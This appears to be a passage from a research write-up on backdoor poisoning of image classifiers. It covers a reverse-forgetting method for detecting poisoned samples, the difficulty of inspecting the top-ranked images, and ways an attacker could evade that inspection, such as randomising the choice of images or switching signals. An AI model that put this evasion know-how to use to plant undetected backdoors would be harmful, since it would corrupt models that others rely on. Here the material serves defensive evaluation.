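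闫 and 尤 (2026), in *基于反向遗忘的后门毒化样本检测* ("Detecting backdoor-poisoned samples by reverse forgetting"), also use forgetting, but to detect poison rather than to predict the attacker's choices. They make a poisoned model forget the features of clean samples while it continues to learn from suspicious ones, then use the entropy of its predictions to identify the poison. Averaged over four classic attacks, the method found 99.28% of poisoned samples and flagged 0.06% of clean ones.

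Inspecting the highest-ranked images first is difficult for three reasons. The defender sees the images after the attacker has added the trigger and perhaps changed the label, so their ranks may differ from the ones the attacker calculated. As with boundary selection, the defender would also need a model that hasn't learned the trigger. Finally, the defender doesn't know which signal the attacker used, and checking the top tenth of each of five unrelated rankings would mean inspecting about 41% of the dataset.

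An attacker who expects this inspection would probably choose from a wider range of images, mix in some random ones or use another signal. In the 20-image example, choosing half the images at random would raise the number of checks from about 540 to 940. These changes would probably lose some of the strength gained through selection, so the test should measure attack success again after each one. A fair result would be the highest success rate that any tested selection rule achieves against the best tested inspection method.
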